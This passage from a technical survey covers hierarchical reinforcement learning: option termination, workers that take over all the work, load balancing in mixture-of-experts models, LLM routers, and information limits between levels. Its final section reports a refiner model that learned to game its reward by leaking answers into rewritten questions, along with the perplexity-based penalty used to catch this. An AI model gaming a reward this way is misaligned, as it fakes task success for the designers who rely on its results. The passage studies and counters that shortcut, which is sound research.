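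### Shared weights and long options

The derivations of option-critic's original gradients assume that the manager, the option policies and the termination functions have separate parameters. This is true when each part has its own table of numbers, but in a deep network the parts usually share most of their layers, as they did in Harb and colleagues' Atari agent. An update meant for the termination functions then also changes the features that the manager and the option policies use, and the original formulas leave out this effect.

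*On the Role of Weight Sharing During Deep Option Learning* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2020) derives one gradient for all the parameters together. Its main new feature is multiplying the manager's update by the termination probability, so the manager learns most in states where the running option is likely to stop and the manager will have to choose. This correction makes little difference if options always stop after one step, because the factor is then always 1, but it matters once a switching penalty has made the options longer.

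Their experiments fit this account. They trained the original and corrected agents on three maze-like Atari games, with no charge for switching options during the first 15 million steps, then raised the charge to 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0. The two agents performed alike at first, but the corrected one did better as options got longer. At a charge of 1.0, the original agent became unstable in all three games.

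After 25 million steps with a fixed switching penalty of 0.3, the corrected agent outscored the uncorrected one in all seven games tested. It scored 318 versus 29 in James Bond and 91 versus 33 in Boxing. Part of the trouble with long options therefore came from an error in the training rule, which a better choice of penalty would not have fixed.

The correction does not stop options from shrinking, because the termination gradient still makes an option more likely to end wherever its advantage is negative. Riemer and colleagues still had to penalize switching, and the same penalty had very different effects across games. After 10 million steps, the corrected agent's options lasted 5.5 steps on average in James Bond and 1,266 in Tutankham, where the manager therefore rarely chose a new option.

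### Training options to stop in predictable places

Harutyunyan and colleagues take the task reward out of the termination update altogether. In their termination critic, the option policies still learn from reward, but the termination functions learn to make each option end in a predictable place. The objective is to minimize

$$H(X_f \mid o)$$

Here $X_f$ is the state in which option $o$ stops, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy is zero if the option always stops at the same doorway, and 2 bits if it stops in any of four cells with equal chance. It is computed across all the states from which the option starts, so a one-step option that starts in many places scores badly because it also ends in many places.

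To train an option when to stop, the agent learns a model of where each option is likely to end. When an option passes through cell A and stops in cell B, the update tends to raise the termination probability in A if, according to the model, the option usually stops there, and to lower it if the option rarely does. A further term corrects for where the option started. Over time, stopping concentrates in a few states that the option often reaches.

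The researchers compared this method with option-critic plus a deliberation cost in the four-room grid. The agents saw the grid as an image, and the goal moved between eight locations every 20 episodes. The manager could see the goal, but the options could not. With the deliberation cost, termination probabilities tended to settle at 1 everywhere or 0 everywhere, the two collapses from the corridor. With the termination critic, termination probabilities were high in small regions and low elsewhere, though not every option settled on a single region.

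The termination critic also learned faster on average across the settings tested, and its options were more useful for planning toward other goals. Hiding the goal from the options probably helped, but the deliberation-cost agent's options couldn't see the goal either and still collapsed, so how termination was trained also mattered.

*When Do Options Help?* calls both the deliberation cost and the termination critic stopgaps that limit how often options terminate without removing the reason terminations increase. That description fits the deliberation cost better, because the termination critic doesn't use the advantage to train termination and so removes that source of drift. The paper leaves open whether either method can be proved to help, since its theorems cover only rules trained on the return.

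If an option never stops, it has no final state, and the predictability objective can then have a trivial solution. Harutyunyan and colleagues did not see this happen, but they could not rule it out in general. The objective also doesn't depend on which state an option ends in, or on whether two options end in the same one. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) therefore trains termination for diversity among options instead.

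In the corridor, predictability rules out two one-step options that take turns, because each stops in four different cells and has an entropy of 2 bits. But it can't distinguish the intended hierarchy from the single option, because an option that always stops at the door and one that always stops at the far end both have zero entropy.

### A cost for each state and option

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, return to the idea of a charge but let the agent learn how large it should be in each state for each option. They argue that leaving an option should cost as much as the agent would lose by doing so. Their target is the gap between the running option and the best alternative, or zero if the running option is not ahead:

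$$y(s,o) = \max\Bigl\{0,\; Q(s,o) - \max_{o' \neq o} Q(s,o')\Bigr\}$$

The agent can't learn this charge by maximizing its return after charges are subtracted. Any positive charge reduces that return, so the best charge would always be zero. Instead, a separate part of the network learns to predict the gap, and the termination update uses this prediction, $C$, in place of a fixed charge. The term $C + \gamma A$ decides the direction of the update.

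If the running option is worth 10.0 and the alternative 9.8, the cost is 0.2. If the manager always picks the best option, the advantage is zero, so the term is +0.2 and the termination probability falls. If the values are swapped, the cost is zero and the term is about −0.2, so the probability rises. The probability can now move in either direction, and the errors in the earlier noise example almost cancel out.

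Ammoura and colleagues first tested the method in the four-room grid with random starts and goals. They trained agents with four options for 5,000 episodes, using ten random seeds per method. One comparison method used a cost that falls as an option runs longer. All the agents reached the goal in every test episode, with these averages:

| Method | Steps to the goal | Option stops per episode | Steps per option |
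|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | 26.6 | 17.1 | 1.5 |
| Fixed cost, 0.005 | 33.0 | 18.5 | 1.7 |
| Fixed cost, 0.01 | 30.2 | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| Duration-based cost | 68.7 | 1.6 | 27.3 |
| Opportunity cost | 19.1 | 6.7 | 3.0 |

The duration-based cost produced by far the longest options and also the longest paths, so option length is a poor measure of success. The opportunity cost gave the shortest paths, but results varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.9 steps, compared with 9.1 without any cost.

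They then used Pinball, in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles to a target. Over the first 250 episodes, the opportunity-cost agent reached the target 99.2% of the time, against 95.3% with the duration-based cost and 92.6% with a fixed cost. In the first ten episodes after the researchers moved the target, the success rates were 52%, 15% and 18%, in the same order, again varying widely between seeds. Over all 250 episodes after the move, they were 96.8%, 89.3% and 87.8%.

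In a separate test, Ammoura and colleagues changed the obstacles so that the old route no longer worked. The opportunity-cost agent succeeded in all of the first ten episodes, compared with 74% for the duration-based cost and 87% for the fixed cost. They attribute the faster recovery to the falling value of the old options, which also lowers the cost of leaving them. This mechanism depends on the critic ranking the options correctly, and the learned cost may lag behind after a change. The critic and the cost also learn from each other's outputs, and the researchers have no proof that this process converges.

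The Pinball results cover success, return and episode length but not how long the options ran, so they show better adaptation but not a better division of labor. In the grid, the options still lasted only three steps on average, and the researchers say they have no evidence of meaningful specialization. The method doesn't favor long options when several are equally good. In the corridor, every option that walks forward has the same value, so the opportunity cost is zero and all 128 ways of dividing the walk remain equally good.

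## Why does one worker end up with all the work?

Workers improve with practice, and in many jointly trained hierarchies only the worker in control gets to practice. If the manager also favors whichever worker has done best so far, a small early lead can grow. The manager picks the leader more often, so the leader learns more and is picked even more often. This can happen even if the workers start out identical, and it doesn't depend on the termination rule that shrinks options to single steps.

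### Six rounds with two identical workers

Take two workers, A and B, that both start with a skill of 0. In each round the manager picks one of them, and only that worker's skill rises, by 0.5. The manager chooses with a softmax rule, which turns the skills $q_A$ and $q_B$ into probabilities:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{q_A}}{e^{q_A} + e^{q_B}}$$

With equal skills, each worker has a 50% chance. One possible run goes like this:

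| Round | Chance of picking A | Worker picked | A's skill afterwards | B's skill afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 62% | A | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 73% | B | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 62% | A | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 73% | A | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 82% | A | 2.5 | 0.5 |

B's turn in round 3 narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The manager has an 88% chance of picking A in round 7 and, if skills keep rising like this, a 72% chance of never picking B again. A's lead began with a coin toss, but by round 6 A is the better worker, so favoring A is the right choice if only the next reward counts.

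The loop weakens if skill levels off. Suppose no skill can exceed 3. A reaches that limit with one more turn. B needs five turns to catch up, but it still has about an 8% chance of being picked in each round, so it eventually will. A manager that always picked the better worker would never give B those turns.

The same loop can also produce a useful split. If A happens to be better in one room and B in another, and practice in one room doesn't help in the other, each worker's lead grows in the room where it started ahead. A single worker takes over when its early practice makes it better in every room.

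### Letting every option learn

Klissarov and Precup (2021), in *Flexible Option Learning*, call this loop the "rich-get-richer" phenomenon and consider it a likely cause of degenerate options. Option-critic updates only the option that is running. Their method updates every option, weighted by the chance that it would have been in control:

$$p(o \mid s, \bar{o}) = \beta_{\bar{o}}(s)\,\mu(o \mid s) + \bigl(1 - \beta_{\bar{o}}(s)\bigr)\,\mathbf{1}[o = \bar{o}]$$

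Here $\bar{o}$ is the option that was running when the agent reached state $s$, $\beta$ is its termination probability, and $\mu$ is the manager's probability of picking option $o$. The last factor is 1 for the option that was running and 0 for the others. If A was running, it stops half the time, and the manager would pick A 80% of the time, then A gets a weight of 0.9 and B gets 0.1. When the next action turns out well, both options become more likely to take it in that state, but the increase is larger for A.

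In the two-worker example, weighted updates would stop the coin toss from giving one worker a lead. If B learned as much from A's experience as from its own, each would gain 0.25 in the first round and they would stay level. But if A were already ahead, it would gain more than B in every round and its lead would still grow.

In the four-rooms grid, the new agent matched option-critic's performance in about half as many episodes. Option-critic used one option far more than the others, while the new agent's options each covered a different part of the grid. Klissarov and Precup also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk forward and then put walls in its way. In one run they show, one option walked forward and the other went around the walls. Degenerate options still appeared with some random seeds and learning rates.

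They also varied the number of options in a task with a simulated two-legged walker. The comparison method, interest option-critic, learns where each option is applicable:

| Number of options | Updates to all options | Interest option-critic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 617 | 326 |
| 4 | 574 | 238 |
| 8 | 535 | 212 |

Sharing experience gave higher scores at every size, but both methods did worse with more options. Klissarov and Precup suggest that the task may be too simple to need eight options.

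Options that learn from the same actions may also become copies of one another. In the four-rooms grid, where each cell had its own table entries, the options were less diverse when every update went to all of them. Mixing in updates to only the running option restored some of that diversity. The researchers saw no clear effect of this kind in a car-driving task where the agent had to generalize between states.

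### Rewarding options for being different

Kamat and Precup (2020), in *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic*, add a bonus to the task reward $R$:

$$R' = (1-\tau)\,R + \tau\,D$$

$D$ measures how much the options' action probabilities differ in the current state, and $\tau$ sets its weight. Since options can differ even if the manager never picks one of them, Kamat and Precup also changed how the agent learns when to stop an option. An option becomes more likely to stop in states where the options differ more than average, and less likely to stop elsewhere. The manager therefore chooses mainly in states where its choice affects what the agent does.

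Researchers counted how many steps each of two options was in control while simulated robots learned to run and hop. Only one option remained in use with option-critic, while both remained in use with the new method. The new method also scored higher than option-critic and PPO, a flat method. It learned more slowly at first, which the researchers attribute to training two options instead of one.

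The options also helped when the task changed. In the four-rooms grid, the two hierarchical agents learned the first goal at nearly the same speed, but the new agent recovered faster once the goal moved, with a gap of almost 70 steps. In a T-shaped maze, the options stopped in the stem, where the agent had not yet chosen a side, and a single option then took it to the goal.

These results suggest that the variety was useful, but the bonus also encourages exploration, which could raise scores even if neither option had a skill the other lacked. The bonus can reward useless differences too. In the eight-step corridor, walking forward is the only good move, so an option can earn the bonus only by sometimes making a worse move.

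In *Attention Option-Critic*, Chunduru and Precup make options attend to different parts of the observation. Each option has a learned mask that scales every part of the observation by a number between 0 and 1. The option's policy, value and termination depend on the masked observation. In the four-rooms grid, the training objective penalizes similarity between the options' masks. It also penalizes masks that change abruptly between neighboring states on a path, which discourages switching between options.

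In an example with four options, option-critic used them 88%, 12%, 0% and 0% of the time. With masks, the shares were 19.5%, 34.3%, 8.1% and 38.1%. The masked agent also learned faster. It adapted when the researchers blocked a hallway, while option-critic failed to adapt in several runs. On Atari games, the masked agent learned about as fast as option-critic and performed slightly better by the end.

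Chunduru and Precup also tried assigning one room to each option by hand. This is about as clear a division of labor as the grid allows, but the agent learned more slowly than with learned masks. Assigning two options to each room helped, but the agent still learned more slowly than plain option-critic. They attribute this to the fixed rooms leaving the manager almost no choice, so every option has to be good before the agent can do well.

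### The same loop inside language models

Mixture-of-experts models can develop the same loop. In each layer, a small router scores the experts for every token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. An expert that gets more tokens gets more training, and as it improves, the router tends to score it higher.

A common countermeasure is a *load-balancing loss*, an extra term that training tries to keep small. Google's Switch Transformer uses this form:

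$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that expert $i$ receives, $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. With four experts, $N \sum f_i P_i$ is 1 when use is perfectly even and 4 when one expert receives every token with certainty. Training reduces the loss by lowering the router's probabilities, most strongly for the experts that receive the most tokens.

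This penalty can conflict with the model's main objective, because it changes the router even when the uneven choice was better. Later models such as DeepSeek-V3 rely mostly on a *bias* instead, which is a number added to each expert's score when the system selects experts. After each batch, the system lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. Suppose two experts score 0.60 and 0.55. Biases of −0.04 and +0.04 turn these into 0.56 and 0.59, so the second expert gets the token. Its original score of 0.55 still determines how much its output counts.

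Balance can disappear quickly when training continues with reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) compares two runs of a language model that differ only in whether the router keeps learning. When the router kept learning, the busiest expert in one layer went from 6 to 16 times the average load within 20 steps. The share of experts with less than a tenth of the average load rose from 0.5% to 22%.

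The researchers then restored the router's original parameters and left the rest of the model as it was. The load returned to nearly its initial balance and benchmark scores didn't change, so the experts had not deteriorated. Only the manager's half of the loop had visibly occurred, though 20 steps may be too few for the neglected workers to fall behind.

In the other run, which had a frozen router throughout, the busiest expert stayed at about 5.5 times the average load while scores rose normally, so the load was far from equal even in a healthy run. The researchers therefore chose to freeze the router during reinforcement learning. But freezing the router doesn't always make training stable. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), a different model with a frozen router still lost much of its performance at around step 120.

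The MiMo comparison measured load and scores but not what each expert had learned to do, so it gives no evidence that balanced use produces specialists. The scores also didn't distinguish the balanced router from the unbalanced one.

### Equal use is not division of labor

A router that dealt out tokens in turn, like cards, would satisfy any balancing rule, and its experts could all be copies of one another. The same is true of a manager that assigns math and writing tasks to two workers:

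| How the manager assigns tasks | A's share of math | A's share of writing | A's share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| By coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| By specialty, with equal numbers of each task | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| By specialty, with nine math tasks in ten | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The last column has the same value for the coin toss and the first pair of specialists, and it makes the second pair look like a collapse.

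Breaking usage down by task matters because training can shift it in opposite directions. *E³-Orch* (2026) describes an orchestrator that learned to choose between a cheap, weaker model and an expensive, stronger one. During training, the cheap model's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on a set of math problems but fell from 55% to 32% on simulated household tasks. The cheap model ended up with most of the math calls and the expensive one with most of the household calls, so neither took over everywhere. The training also rewarded low cost, so these shares reflect price as well as skill.

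In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrator assigns subtasks to three fixed language models. Before training, it sent most calls to one of them, GPT-OSS-20B. After training, the three received 34.2%, 33.1% and 32.6% of calls. But random assignment would also produce a nearly even split, and the reward included a bonus for using at least three different tools.

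Average accuracy was 70.5% with all three models and 65.5% with only Qwen3-30B, which suggests that variety helped. But the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of variety from the effect of removing GPT-OSS-20B, which had done better than Qwen3-30B on its own when it took a majority vote over several answers.

Sometimes dividing the work brings little benefit. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) tested a router built to avoid three common faults of commercial routers. With a well-chosen pair of models, the router's performance was within noise of random assignment. Even with perfect knowledge of each query's difficulty, using more than two models added at most one percentage point.

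### When one subagent dominates

Designers of language-model teams often train only the orchestrator. The subagents then can't improve with practice, but one can still end up with most of the work.

An orchestrator may strongly prefer certain workers before any training. In a pilot study for *ToolOrchestra* (2025), researchers told models to get the best results at the lowest cost. As orchestrator, Qwen3-8B passed 73% of its tasks to GPT-5, while GPT-5 chose itself or GPT-5-mini 98% of the time.

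Limited feedback is another cause. *RouterWorld* (Li, Emelin and colleagues, 2026) tested routers that receive feedback only on the model they chose. One router ended up always choosing the largest model. It got 89.1% of queries right, but its score on a measure that also counts speed fell 79% short of the optimum. When the routers' choices determined what they learned from next, most improved little, while routers that deliberately tried other models kept improving.

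Skewed training data can have the same effect. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the routers almost always chose the smallest model, which was the correct label for 79.3% of the test queries. Prediction errors can also concentrate the work on one model. According to *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), routers that predict a score for each model increasingly choose the most expensive one as the budget grows, because small errors in the scores decide between models that are almost equally good. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) proposes training the router to rank the models instead of predicting their scores.

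A log in which one subagent does nearly everything therefore doesn't show that the feedback loop was responsible. But Zhang's May 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, describes something close to that loop, in which an orchestrator under a shared reward sends nearly all tasks to one subagent that happens to be slightly above average. Zhang lists this among five recurring failures of orchestration training and found no general fix.

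The survey covers 84 works that Zhang selected and classified alone, 51 of them directly about teams of language models. Zhang warns against using its counts to estimate how common anything is in the field. The passages on dominance cite no experiment that measured it, so they support it as a plausible risk rather than an established pattern. To isolate the effect of the loop, researchers would have to train the same team twice, once with subagents that learn and once with frozen ones, and check whether one subagent's lead grows more when the subagents learn.

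## Can limits on what each level sees or sends keep the roles apart?

Limiting what each level sees, or how much one level can tell the other, is a more direct way to keep the roles apart than spreading work evenly among workers, which doesn't settle how to divide work between the manager and the workers. Hiding the task from a worker stops it from taking over the manager's job, and letting the manager send only a few bits stops it from picking every action.

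### Hiding the task from the worker

Dayan and Hinton's information hiding kept a worker from seeing the task its manager had received. *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (Tirumala, Noh and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar rule to simulated robots that walked to targets and pushed boxes. The manager saw everything, including the task, while the worker saw only the robot's body and, where needed, the boxes' positions. At every time step, the manager sent the worker a set of numbers, which the worker turned into motor commands.

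A worker that doesn't observe which of several tasks it is in needs the manager's message, so hiding the task helps prevent both a dominant worker and one that ignores its instructions. Hiding the goal changes nothing in the eight-step corridor, because the goal is always at the far end and a single option can learn to walk there without any message.

Tirumala and colleagues also hid information about the robot's body from the manager. They trained a hierarchy on a robot with 8 motors, then kept the manager and trained a new worker for a robot with 12. With the body hidden and a penalty on the manager's messages, reusing the manager worked better than training both levels from scratch. A manager that can't see the joints can't easily dictate their movements, so the result is some evidence that it had learned to give more general instructions.

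In the other experiments, though, the manager did see the joints. Hiding the task from the worker does not stop such a manager from sending motor commands at every step, so the message itself has to be limited.

### Putting a price on information

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In a T-shaped maze, an agent starts at the foot of the stem, and the goal is equally likely to be at the end of the left or right arm. The agent walks forward in the stem wherever the goal is, so its action there carries 0 bits about the goal. At the junction, a correct turn reveals which arm holds the goal, so the action carries 1 bit.

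Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, subtract this quantity from the return:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[\text{return}] - \beta\, I(A;G \mid S)$$

Here $I(A;G \mid S)$ is the information that the action $A$ carries about the goal $G$ beyond what the state $S$ already provides, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

To estimate the penalty, one compares the agent with a *default policy* $\pi_0$, which sees the state but not the goal. The ideal default policy is the agent's own behavior averaged over all goals. The mutual information is then the average KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

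$$I(A;G \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid S,G)\,\log_2 \frac{\pi(a \mid S,G)}{\pi_0(a \mid S)}\right]$$

At the junction, the default policy turns left or right with equal probability. The penalty is $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit for an agent that always turns the correct way, and 0.53 bits for one that does so 90% of the time. In the stem, the agent and the default policy act the same way, so the penalty is zero.

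Averaging over every possible goal often takes too much computation, so InfoBot uses an approximation. An encoder turns the state and goal into a code, and a decoder picks the action from the state and the code. The action can't reveal more about the goal than the code does, so Goyal and colleagues penalize the code by its distance from a fixed bell-shaped distribution. Because this distribution stands in for the true average, the penalty can overestimate how much the code reveals about the goal but never underestimate it. The agent may therefore also be penalized for a code that varies with the state and reveals nothing about the goal.

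The encoder resembles a manager and the decoder a worker, though InfoBot trains them as one policy. Tirumala and colleagues apply the same kind of penalty to an actual manager's messages. In one version, the default policy predicts that each message will resemble the last, so a message that stays the same is penalized less than one that keeps changing, which favors goals over step-by-step commands.

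### What the penalty achieved

Goyal and colleagues tested InfoBot in a grid of nine connected rooms, where the agent starts in the center and must find an object in one of the outer rooms. They trained it with small rooms and measured how often it succeeded in larger ones:

| Agent | Medium rooms | Large rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard goal-conditioned agent | 56% | 36% |
| InfoBot with the penalty off | 44% | 24% |
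| InfoBot | 81% | 61% |

Without the penalty, the encoder and decoder did worse than the standard agent, so the gain came from the penalty, not the architecture. The trained agent had learned to move from doorway to doorway, which works in rooms of any size. In another test, agents trained in a maze of 6 by 6 cells had to find goals in an 11 by 11 maze. InfoBot succeeded 64% of the time and FeUdal Networks 37%, averaged over three random seeds.

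The penalty also shows where the goal matters. Goyal and colleagues call the places where the agent departs from its default behavior *decision states*. In the T-shaped maze, the agent must follow the whole stem whatever the goal is, so only the junction is a decision state. An agent that received a bonus for visiting such states solved 85% of new five-room mazes, compared with 54% for the best alternative. Decision states are natural places for a manager to step in, and task reward alone doesn't supply such boundaries. However, they exist only if there are several goals, and InfoBot itself doesn't switch policies at them.

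A default policy can also be learned. In *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019), it learns by imitating the agent but sees only part of the agent's information, usually just information about the robot's body. It therefore learns general walking behavior, and a KL penalty discourages the agent from departing from this behavior. When a four-legged robot walked to a series of targets, the KL divergence was low between targets and rose sharply near each one, where the robot had to stop and turn. If the default policy saw everything the agent sees, it could copy the agent, and the penalty would no longer separate general habits from goal-directed choices.

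The penalty made learning considerably faster when rewards were rare and the robot had a complex body, but it had little or no effect when rewards were frequent or the body was simple. Galashov and colleagues also tested it in 3D mazes with 648 possible actions. Even a default policy that saw nothing helped there, because it learned to move forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%. The gain disappeared with a smaller set of actions chosen by hand. Part of the benefit thus comes from learning which actions are worth trying, which has little to do with dividing the work.

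Tirumala and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion. The penalty sped up learning with or without a hierarchy, and the hierarchy did at least as well as the flat version, with a larger advantage on harder tasks. These experiments measured returns and learning speed, so they show that the penalty is useful but provide less evidence about whether the manager and worker kept their roles.

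### How tight should the limit be?

Suppose a manager picks one of four equally likely goals every ten steps. Naming the goal takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the manager instead dictates one of four equally likely actions at every step, it sends 2 bits ten times, or 20 bits in total. What a limit allows depends on where it falls:

| Limit per ten steps | What the manager can send |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | Which two of the four goals to consider |
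| 2 bits | The goal |
| 10 bits | The goal and four of the ten actions |
| 20 bits | Every action |

At 20 bits, the limit is too loose to stop the manager from controlling each step, while at 1 bit the worker can't find out which goal to pursue. Designers who know the number of goals can work out a sensible limit in advance, but in most of these methods they set a weight instead, and the amount of information follows from it.

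The T-shaped maze shows how the weight works. If the correct arm pays 1 and the other nothing, the agent does best when it turns the right way with probability $p$, where

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 2^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, the agent turns the right way 97% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, this falls to 67%, and with $\beta = 5$ it falls to 53%, so the agent nearly ignores the goal. Like the deliberation cost, the weight $\beta$ needs tuning to the size of the rewards.

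Variational autoencoders, which learn to compress data, can fail in a similar way. An encoder turns an input, such as a sentence, into a short code, and a decoder reconstructs the input from that code. During training, a KL term penalizes information in the code. If the decoder is strong enough to predict each word from the words before it, information in the code helps little but is still penalized. Training can then remove nearly all of that information, and the decoder ignores the code. Galashov and colleagues point out that their objective closely resembles the one for variational autoencoders.

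In a hierarchy, a worker that can solve the task without the manager's message is the counterpart of a strong decoder. If it sees the task, it can ignore the manager without losing reward. When the task is hidden, ignoring the manager lowers the reward, so the failure is visible in the score. Hiding the task therefore complements a penalty on the message, because it gives the worker a reason to use the message while the penalty keeps the message small.

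Even a well-chosen limit measures only how much information the manager sends, so it can fail to stop the manager from doing the worker's job. Suppose the worker only replays a list of ten actions from the manager. If there is exactly one good route to each of the four goals, only four lists are possible from a given starting position. The list then carries 2 bits, the same as the name of the goal, so the mutual information is no higher than in the intended hierarchy. The figure of 20 bits applies only when the actions vary independently. A penalty on each separate message, like the one that favors unchanging orders, may still penalize the list more heavily than the goal's name.

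### Which information to hide

Hiding more isn't always better. Salter, Hartikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, varied what a default policy for the manager could see. They first trained a hierarchy on demonstrations in which an agent walked down two corridors in a given order or a robot arm stacked two blocks. They then kept the worker and the default policy fixed and trained a new manager on related tasks, with a penalty for departing from the default. The average returns were:

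| What the default policy saw | Two corridors (maximum 1) | Four corridors (maximum 8) | Four blocks (maximum 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned default policy | 0.00 | 2.30 | 0.00 |
| Current observation | 0.00 | 2.96 | 2.05 |
| One earlier step as well | 0.80 | 6.33 | 3.13 |
| Ten earlier steps | 0.25 | 4.12 | 1.25 |
| Twenty earlier steps | 0.15 | 3.79 | 1.10 |
| Twenty steps with a learned filter | 0.92 | 7.03 | 3.36 |

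Salter and colleagues explain this as a trade-off and prove a theorem for each side. A default policy that sees more can imitate the old behavior more closely, but its inputs can also differ more between the old tasks and the new one. For example, an agent that has only ever walked down two corridors will have an unfamiliar history when it enters a third.

The learned filter gave the best results in all three tasks. It scales each input up or down, and training rewards it for relying on few of them. It put most of its weight on the agent's recent actions. In the block task, it also filtered out parts of the observation. The best choice of inputs therefore depended on the task, and designers would have had trouble guessing it.

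This study's indirect lesson for the division of labor is that a limit suited to the training tasks may be too loose or too tight for later ones. The study doesn't show what to hide from a worker, because the worker saw the same information in every version of the hierarchy.

### Workers that bid for control

An information limit can also replace the manager. In Goyal, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives*, each worker, which they call a primitive, decides how much information to take from the current state. The limit here applies to information about the state, not the goal. Each time step works as follows:

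1. Every worker encodes the state. The KL divergence between its code and a fixed distribution, $L_k$, measures how much information it requests.
2. A softmax rule turns these amounts into shares of control, $\alpha_k = e^{L_k} / \sum_j e^{L_j}$.
3. The system picks a worker by its share, usually the one with the largest, and that worker acts.
4. Each worker receives its share of the reward and pays for the information it requested.

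If two workers request 2 units and 1 unit of information, their shares of control are 73% and 27%. A worker that always requests a lot will often be in control, but it is penalized for its requests even in states where it earns no reward. It does better to request information only where it can earn one, so the workers should specialize.

Goyal and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk through a maze to one of several goals. All the methods started from a policy that could already walk, and the new method started with four copies of it:

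| Method | 3 goals | 10 goals |
|---|---|---|
| Flat policy | 11% | 4% |
| Option-critic | 18% | 7% |
| Meta-learned hierarchy | 32% | 5% |
| Workers with a learned manager | 21% | 11% |
| Workers that bid for control | 68% | 40% |

In a separate task, where a simulated figure imitated human movements, four workers handled different groups of states and goals. This is better evidence of specialization than equal use of the workers would be.

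But the information limit did not achieve this alone. Goyal and colleagues added another penalty to prevent one worker from staying active all the time. It favors an even spread of control and penalizes the largest requests. The method also has no manager whose role could collapse, so it can't help designers who want a separate planning level.

### Leaked answers in language models

Language models usually pass text to one another, and a manager can do the worker's job by including the answer in that text. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model, the refiner, to rewrite questions before other models, the solvers, answered them. Only the refiner was trained, so this was not joint training, but the refiner had the same incentive as a jointly trained manager because its reward depended on whether the solver's answer was correct.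 The easiest way to earn that reward is to put the answer into the rewritten question.

To discourage this, Zhou and colleagues subtract 1 from the reward when a rewrite makes the correct answer much easier to predict. They measure this with *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among at each token. A separate judge model computes the perplexity of the correct answer $y^*$ after the original question $x$ and after the rewrite $x'$. The penalty applies if

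$$\frac{\text{PPL}(y^* \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y^* \mid x')} > 5$$

In hierarchy terms, a rewrite may supply at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits about each token of the answer. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, so leaking it gives no net reward.

One test question asked for the number of real solutions to an equation, which is 7. The answer's perplexity was 35.8 after the original question and 1.1 after a rewrite stating that the answer is seven, a ratio of about 33. A rewrite that gave the answer as $2^3 - 1$ still had a ratio of 17.5, although a search for the digit 7 would have missed it. Questions with obvious answers don't trigger the penalty, because the answer is easy to predict even before the rewrite. Rewording "What is 1+1?" gave a ratio of only 1.17.

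Zhou and colleagues chose a threshold of 5, which gave the best balance between missed leaks and false alarms. On rewrites with deliberately added leaks, a threshold of 4 caught 87% of them, and a threshold of 10 caught only half.

They also trained a refiner without the penalty and compared accuracy on two sets of math problems:

| Solver and test | No refiner | Refiner without penalty | Refiner with penalty |
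|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, MATH-500 | 49.05% | 53.78% | 54.40% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM-Plus | 45.28% | 59.42% | 61.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 46.12% | 53.28% | 54.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Plus | 67.24% | 70.05% | 71.76% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 76.68% | 81.15% | 83.00% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM-Plus | 81.75% | 83.82% | 85.43% |

The penalty added 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points, and without it the refiner kept more than half of its benefit. The training curves show a clearer difference. Without the penalty, accuracy on held-out problems rose quickly and later declined, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the refiner learning to exploit shortcuts.

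The comparison measures accuracy, not how much of the reasoning each model did. The penalty targets leaks of the final answer, but the refiner can still do some of the steps. For example, the refiner turned a question about the sum of all multiples of 3 between 100 and 200 into one about the sum of a series that runs from 102 to 198 in steps of 3. Zhou and colleagues classify this as removing ambiguity, but the refiner had also worked out the first and last terms. Whether that counts as collapse depends on what the designers wanted the solver to do. The test also requires a known correct answer, so it suits training on checkable problems better than everyday use.

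### Does a length limit help?

Capping the length of a message is simpler than measuring leaks, but it sets a very high limit on how much information the message can carry. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single token can carry up to $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits. Two tokens could therefore hold the 20 bits needed to dictate ten actions, if the manager and worker shared a suitable code. Ordinary English carries much less information per token, so a cap is stricter for plain prose, but an outcome reward gives jointly trained models no direct reason to keep writing that way.

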